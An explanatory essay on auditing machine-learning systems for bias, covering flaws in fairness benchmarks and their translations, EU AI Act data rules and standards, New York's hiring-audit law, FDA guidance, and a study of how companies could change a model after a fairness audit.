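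Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, measured how much the choice of dataset matters. From 44 datasets, they formed 136 combinations of a dataset and a group attribute (or a pair of attributes). On each combination, they compared ordinary training with seven methods for making models fairer, using five random splits of the data, for a total of 5,440 models. The methods often changed the scores by 0.01 or less. Their rankings varied considerably, and no method was consistently best. One influential property of a dataset was how easily a person's group could be inferred from the rest of their record. A method that performs best on Adult and COMPAS may therefore do poorly on a bank's own data.

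Simson and colleagues offer small collections of datasets, chosen to give varied results, for researchers who can't test on all of them. Nearly 60% of the datasets in the full set come from the United States, so even results from the full set are weak evidence of how a method would work elsewhere.

### Norwegian salmon

StereoSet classifies one of its items as a test of racial stereotypes. The item begins with somebody saying how much they like Norwegian salmon (misspelled). The model then has to choose between an exchange student who stars in art shows and one who stars in the football team.

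Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined four such benchmarks in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs measure which of two sentences a model assigns a higher probability. WinoBias and Winogender measure whether a model can identify whom a pronoun refers to, and whether it does so more accurately when the person's job fits a gender stereotype. Four of the researchers checked samples of 100 items, or all 120 for Winogender.

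| Benchmark | Items | No fault found | No fault, or only basic ones such as typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, fill in the blank | 2,106 | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, choose the next sentence | 2,123 | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 1,508 | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, grammar is enough | 792 | 38% | 48% |
| WinoBias, needs knowledge of the world | 792 | 22% | 28% |
| Winogender | 120 | 58% | 59% |

The standard was strict, since a single fault disqualified an item. But the last column shows that correcting the basic faults would make few items usable, because most had deeper problems. One pair in CrowS-Pairs compares a Scottish racehorse with an American one. In another, one version says that Vince had very little money because he was poor and the other says it was because he was rich, so any competent language model will rate the first version as more likely.

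Some benchmark items cannot detect the stereotype that matters. One StereoSet item compares "caring" with "mean" as descriptions of a mother. The harmful belief is that mothers are more caring than *fathers*, and the item cannot test for it because it doesn't mention fathers.

Blodgett and colleagues also question the 50% target. The pairs were not designed so that an unbiased model would pick the stereotype half the time, and some of the alternatives are true statements that a good model should rate as more likely. The scoring also gives every item the same weight, however harmful the stereotype. A model could reach 50% by strongly favouring stereotypes about one group and strongly rejecting them about another.

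### Lower scores in other languages

Developers often translate these benchmarks to compare a model's fairness across languages. Kumar tested whether such comparisons can be trusted, using ten open models of 7 to 11 billion parameters. The test had 362 English items: 200 from StereoSet, 125 from BBQ and 37 that Kumar wrote. Kumar translated them into seven languages with Google Translate.

| Language | Average score | Items on which the stereotype won | Same choice as in English |
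|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.536 | 63% | – |
| Spanish | 0.528 | 57% | 63% |
| French | 0.519 | 57% | 62% |
| Chinese | 0.517 | 54% | 58% |
| Arabic | 0.516 | 56% | 59% |
| Korean | 0.510 | 54% | 56% |
| Hindi | 0.506 | 54% | 57% |
| Swahili | 0.505 | 51% | 54% |

All ten models scored lower in every other language than in English, so they appear to be fairer outside English. Kumar reworded the English items, mostly by translating them into German, Finnish or Japanese and back, to see how much scores change when the language stays the same. The average score typically changed by 0.008. The drops from English in Hindi, Korean and Swahili were clearly larger than rewording could explain, the drop in Spanish was not, and the other three were borderline.

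Even a real fall in the average does not show that a model is fairer. Suppose a model scores 0.6 on each of two items in English, and 0.8 and 0.2 on the Hindi versions. Its average falls from 0.6 to 0.5, which looks neutral, but its preference on each item is stronger in Hindi.

The models' preferences seem to have been about as strong in most other languages as in English, but to have followed a different pattern. Scores were on average 0.12 away from neutral in English and 0.11 to 0.16 away in most of the other languages. Hindi's figure was lower, but only because its sentences were longer. An item's English score had a correlation of 0.48 with its score after rewording, but only 0.23 with its score after translation.

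Bad translations explain little of this. The correlation was still only 0.27 for the 69% of translations that a language model judged fully faithful. Rewording an item within Hindi gave a correlation of 0.84, so the scores were not simply erratic in other languages. No native speaker checked the translations, and Kumar could not determine whether the models have different associations in Hindi or whether the translated sentences no longer express the same stereotype.

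The test was also too small for some of the differences it was meant to detect. With about 360 items, it had only a 19% chance of detecting a shift of 0.02 in a single model, and Kumar estimates that a reliable test would need about 850. Simple mistakes could also have changed the conclusion. When Kumar deliberately misread the StereoSet and BBQ labels in ways that could easily happen by accident, English appeared slightly *anti*-stereotypical, at 0.49, and none of the falls was reliable.

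### Whether scores predict what happens in use

A fairness score is most useful if it predicts how a system will treat people. When a system advises officials, the outcome also depends on what they do with the advice. Bao and colleagues report that many judges ignore the recommendations of risk assessment programs, and that some studies suggest they do so more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Local authorities also decide what counts as "high risk". In one comparison of several programs, the predicted chance of re-arrest for people with that label ranged from 10% to 42%. So a program with equal error rates could still lead to unequal detention.

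Researchers dispute whether scores on stereotype tests reflect bias in the text that models write. Desai and colleagues found indirect evidence that they may not. If two tests of gender bias both predicted how a model treats women, they should rank models in a similar order. But the ranking on one benchmark's gender questions was closer to the ranking on the same benchmark's race questions than to the ranking on another benchmark's gender questions. A test's design seems to affect the result more than the type of bias the test is supposed to measure.

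The question about Maria and John suggests why BBQ's accuracy score rises with reasoning ability. A model may choose John because of a stereotype, or because it didn't notice that the passage doesn't contain the answer. As models get better at reasoning, their scores can rise even if their associations stay the same. This matters because companies often report BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for a new commercial model.

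DecodingTrust-Fair has a similar weakness. Its task is the same as in the Adult dataset, predicting whether a described person earns more than $50,000. It penalises differences between groups in the answers, so a model with more accurate information about real inequality can get a worse score.

All of this compares tests with other tests, not with what happened to a product's users.

### The case for keeping the tests

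Defenders of group comparisons can cite Gender Shades as evidence that a small test set can reveal a large gap. Its test set had only about 270 darker-skinned women, so IBM's error rate for them had a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The gap between their error rate and that of lighter-skinned men was more than 34 points, far too large for that margin to explain.

The defence of stereotype tests is more cautious. Tests of something as broad as bias can disagree without being faulty. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs of health that need not rise and fall together. Blodgett and colleagues worry that their criticism could discourage people from testing at all. They also see an advantage in test items written by many online workers, who can think of stereotypes that a few researchers would miss.

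Blodgett and colleagues ask the makers of a benchmark to state which stereotypes it covers and what a fair model should do on each item, and to involve people who have experienced the harm. Desai and colleagues suggest comparing a new test with existing ones before releasing it, and have published the answers of their 53 models to make this easier. At least one test, OR-Bench, has passed such a check. It measures whether models refuse harmless requests, and its results agreed much more closely with those of other over-refusal tests than with those of knowledge or reasoning tests.

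Kumar recommends that anyone comparing languages report how much scores change when items are only reworded, and whether individual items keep their scores after translation. Li and colleagues would go further and not treat a result as confirmed evidence until the software that produced it has passed a fixed list of checks.

An auditor assessing a particular product can also test it directly. If a bank in the invented city used a language model to draft replies to loan applicants, the auditor could submit each application twice, changing only the applicant's stated group, and have people compare the replies without knowing which group each was for. Stating the group may be unrealistic, because few applicants mention it. Names would look more natural, but Blodgett and colleagues warn that benchmark makers rarely check whether a name signals the intended group.

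## What the law requires and who checks

Auditors can choose which of these checks to run, but the data rules in Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will soon require developers who sell high-risk systems in the European Union to run some of them. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or helps doctors diagnose patients.

### Eight practices and a standard of quality

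Paragraph 2 of the article lists eight practices that developers must adopt for their training, validation and test data. The table summarises the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page and gives an example of what each practice could mean for the datasets discussed so far.

| Practice | What a developer might have to explain | Whose view it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Design choices | Why the model predicts one outcome and not another | What a model would learn |
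| Collection and origin, and the original purpose of personal data | Whether group C's photographs came from volunteers or the police | Sources and collection |
| Labelling, cleaning, merging and similar steps | How many of C's records the cleaning removed | Sources and collection |
| Assumptions about what the data measure | Why a patient's costs can stand for need | What a model would learn |
| Availability, quantity and suitability | Whether 200 records from C are enough | Enough data on every group |
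| Examination for harmful or illegal bias | Whether the labels are worse for one group | All four |
| Measures to detect, prevent and reduce that bias | What changed after the examination | All four |
| Gaps that prevent compliance, and how to fill them | Who will recruit the missing people over 80 | Enough data on every group |

This list includes much of what auditors who prioritize provenance want. But it leaves out consent, which data protection law covers, and the number of people who refused to take part.

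Paragraph 3 sets a standard for the data themselves. For the system's purpose, they must be relevant and "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible. They must also have suitable statistical properties for the people or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. The Commission's 2021 proposal had asked for data that were simply representative, free of errors and complete. (The Commission's summary of the article, which has no legal force, still leaves out the qualifications.)

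The word "representative" in Article 10 appeals to auditors who compare a dataset with a census, but "sufficiently" suggests that the match need not be exact. Together with the duty to assess the quantity of data, this wording seems to favour coverage. But Article 10 gives no measure or threshold, so it does not settle a dispute between the invented city's developer, who could cite the dataset's high score on the index of representativeness, and a critic, who could cite the shortage of records from group C.

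Developers may also meet the standard by combining datasets. This helps a developer who buys extra records from group C, but combining sources can create a shortcut, as it did with the scans from Northside and Southside.

For systems developed without training a model, the duties cover only the test data. Many companies now build on a model that somebody else trained, and may know little about its data. An amended Article 25 requires the supplier and the company to agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs to comply. The European Union also made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

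### Data from the place of use

Article 10(4) also requires data to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. Under Article 42(1), the law presumes that a system meets this requirement if developers trained and tested it on data that reflect that setting.

A classifier trained on HAM10000's Australian and Austrian skin images would probably not qualify for this presumption of compliance in Lisbon clinics, even if it tested well on Lisbon patients, because both the training data and the test data must be suitable. The developer could still try to prove compliance another way.

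The presumption does not extend to the rest of Article 10. For example, a hospital could train software on its own patients' records, which would reflect the setting very well, and still use health care costs as a label for patients' need for care.

The Act is even less specific about benchmarks. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, in cooperation with measurement and benchmarking bodies, but it does not require providers to use them. Providers must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used in the instructions for use, along with its performance for particular groups where appropriate. They can therefore choose a test that makes their system look good, unless a standard or an authority rules it out.

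### Later dates, and systems that escape

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Type of high-risk system | Date |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, education, credit and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

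Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling the same version without meeting Article 10. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

Article 10 no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028. It can also limit the data rules for other products whose own safety laws give at least equal protection.

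### Standards that are still drafts

Technical standards are supposed to turn phrases such as "sufficiently representative" into something a developer can test. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them. The European Commission then checks a finished standard against the Act, according to its *General FAQ*. If the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers who follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

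The scope of the draft on datasets, prEN 18284, includes metrics and methods for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*. The draft on bias, prEN 18283, covers bias in data and bias from an algorithm's design. Its scope, in DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), includes bias unwanted by the provider and the deployer "according to their specification". This wording is a little worrying because the people a system misjudges don't write its specification.

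The published outlines of the dataset and bias standards give little idea of how anyone will measure representativeness. Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, presented them in June 2025 as head of the working group. The dataset standard had sections on governance, raw data, annotations, release, maintenance and the use of datasets, including the independence of test data. None of the headings mentioned representativeness. The bias standard had a section on measures of bias, marked "help welcomed".

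Davenport also said the group was not trying to standardise the permission to use sensitive data, now in Article 4a, because it is not a requirement and because the committee lacked the knowledge to define terms such as "strictly necessary". "Sufficiently representative" could be just as hard to define.

Both standards are late. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted a faster procedure, aiming to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. If a draft passes its public enquiry, they can skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS reports that critics say a smaller drafting group and fewer steps weaken the principle of consensus.

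The faster procedure does not guarantee a quick result. A companion standard on quality management failed its first enquiry vote and drew 1,288 comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). That standard had come out by July 2026, when Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) still listed the dataset and bias standards as under development. DIN, the German standards body, dates the bias draft to November 2026, though this may be a planned date. A draft released then could hardly get through an enquiry and become a finished standard by the end of the year.

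More time may not solve the problem. *Standardised bias?* questions whether it is feasible or legitimate to leave such matters to standards bodies. Engineers can calculate how precisely 400 records measure an error rate, but they have no special authority to decide whether that precision is good enough for group C, because that depends partly on who should bear the mistakes.

### Two American comparisons

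Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

The auditor compares outcomes and need not look at the training data. For a tool that selects candidates, the main figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

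If a tool selects 50% of applicants from group A, the highest rate of any group, and 30% from group C, then C's ratio is 0.6. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool.

Under the city's 2023 rules, an auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary explains why and still gives the group's numbers. Group C makes up less than 2% of the invented city's dataset. If the applicants had the same mix as the dataset, C's underrepresentation would allow the auditor to omit its ratio.

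Medical devices get closer scrutiny. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that makers of AI devices describe where their data came from, how they collected them, and how well the data represent the patients who will use the device. It also recommended that makers report results for subgroups and use test data that are independent of the training data. FDA guidance is not binding, but a company that ignores it risks questions or delay when the agency reviews its application.

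| Rule | Asks about training data | Asks for results by group | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most stand-alone systems | Yes, in detail | Where appropriate | The provider |
| New York City, hiring tools | No | Yes | An independent auditor, every year |
| FDA guidance, medical devices | Yes | Yes | Agency staff, for devices that need a submission |

Europe's rules impose far more data requirements on a hiring tool's provider than New York's do, but of the two, only New York's require an outsider to examine the results.

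### Providers that assess themselves

Under Article 43(2), the providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance. They check their quality management and technical documentation against the Act and sign a declaration. They do this without a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has approved to assess products.

Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the exception. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise a notified body must do the assessment. The dataset and bias standards will therefore affect both who checks a face recognition system and what the check involves.

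Regulated products are assessed under their own safety laws, often with a notified body involved. That body can have full access to the training, validation and test data if it needs this for the assessment. If the training data don't meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid an outside assessment by following standards. The European Union now allows this for AI products only if the standards or specifications also cover all the Act's technical requirements, including those on data.

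Supporters of self-assessment can argue that a provider knows its data better than an outsider could, and can repeat its checks whenever the system changes. Qualified outsiders are also scarce. The Act's recitals justify self-assessment partly by the limited experience of professional certifiers outside product safety. The Act's new list of codes for approving notified bodies includes no stand-alone systems except biometric ones, so it has no category for an organisation that wants to certify hiring tools. Article 4a also seems to prevent providers from showing outsiders the sensitive data they use to look for bias.

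After a provider has assessed itself, national authorities can still demand its documentation and datasets. They can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain the documentation through those authorities. This oversight works only if the authorities have enough staff to use their powers, and delays in setting them up were one reason for postponing the rules.

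One reason for outside audits is that the provider has a conflict of interest. If it decides that 200 records are not "sufficiently representative", it has to pay for more. Even honest providers make choices that make their systems look good. In IBM's own test after Gender Shades, its system's error rate for darker-skinned women was far below the rate that outside researchers measured. The bias in the American hospital software came to light only after independent researchers compared its scores with patients' health.

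Outside auditors have conflicts of interest too, since the company under audit usually chooses and pays them. A legal duty to hire one may achieve little without enforcement. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) looked for audits under the New York law on the websites of 391 employers and found 18. Many of the other employers may not have used a tool that the law covers, but employers largely decide that for themselves, so outsiders can't easily tell.

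Letting providers assess themselves seems easier to defend for their records of how they collected the data than for the final test. An outsider could run that test on a fresh sample of people, kept secret until then, and report the error rates for each group. This would cost much less than a full audit and prevent the provider from tuning its system to the test.

### Changing the model after the audit

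Even an outside test conducted honestly applies only to the model the auditor saw. In *Fairness Auditing*, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) calculated how much a company could change its model after the test without contradicting the results.

In one audit setting, the auditor picks up to B people from a dataset and sees the model's decision on each. The company may then use a different model, as long as it makes the same decisions on those people. The audit measures unfairness as the statistical parity gap, which here is the difference in approval rates between groups.

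A company that wanted the widest possible gap would approve everybody whom it had rejected in the favoured group and reject everybody whom it had approved in the other. Let N be the number of people whose decisions it would reverse. Each person the auditor checks fixes one decision, so at least N − B remain open to change. Reversing one decision moves a group's approval rate by 1 divided by the size of the group. Dividing by the size of the larger group, s, therefore gives the smallest possible effect:

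increase in the gap ≥ (N − B) / s

If B is larger than N, the limit is zero. The formula is exact when the groups are the same size.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups and approves 60% of the first group and 50% of the second. It would want to reverse 400 rejections in the first group and 500 approvals in the second, so N is 900. The table shows how far the gap could grow from its original 10 percentage points. The last column is a calculation for an auditor who picks people at random.

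| People checked | Possible gap if the auditor picks the best people | Possible gap if the auditor picks at random |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 points | 91 points |
| 500 | 50 points | about 78 points |
| 900 | 10 points | about 60 points |
| 1,800 | 10 points | 19 points |

The middle column is generous to the auditor, who would need to know the bank's decisions before choosing whose to check.

The auditor should start with a small group, because each decision has a larger effect on that group's approval rate. If the bank had 950 applicants from the favoured group and 50 from group C, with the same approval rates, checking the 25 approved applicants from C would limit the possible gap to 50 points instead of 100.

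An auditor usually also wants the sample to give a fair picture of the model, and this leaves fewer checks for the decisions most open to manipulation. Verma and colleagues extended the calculation to auditors whose sample must show a gap within a tolerance α of the true one. If the sample has equal numbers from each group, then

increase in the gap ≥ (N − ½B(1 + t)) / s

where t is the original gap plus α. With 200 checks and a tolerance of 5 points, the bank's gap could grow by 78.5 points instead of 70. The definition ignores which group is ahead, however, and the best sample in this calculation would show the *disadvantaged* group ahead by 15 points. No auditor should publish that, so the true cost of a fair picture is slightly higher.

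These figures assume that the company can build a model that makes any pattern of decisions. The researchers also tested logistic regression (a simple formula) and a small neural network on three datasets: student performance records, German Credit and COMPAS. For each, they searched for the most biased model that still agreed with the audit. The possible manipulation was consistently smaller than the theory allowed, and it shrank as the auditor checked more people. For logistic regression on COMPAS, very little was possible once the auditor had checked more than about 50 people. A simple formula cannot reverse one person's decision without affecting many similar people.

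Choosing people near the model's borderline between approval and rejection worked better than choosing at random, especially for the neural network. Companies that started with a more biased model generally ended with a wider gap. The datasets are small and old, and the neural network had only three layers, so a company with a large modern model might get much closer to the theoretical limit.

The result is a strong argument against relying on a single audit, but large changes are easy to catch afterwards. If the bank's gap had grown to 80 points, testing the model in use on 20 new applicants from each group would almost certainly reveal it. Smaller changes take more people to detect. With 400 from each group, the margin of error on the gap would be about 7 points. Verma and colleagues suggest repeated audits and monitoring of models in use. An auditor could also keep a digital fingerprint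 of the approved model and check it against the model the company is running, which would reveal any change, provided the company gave access to the real system.
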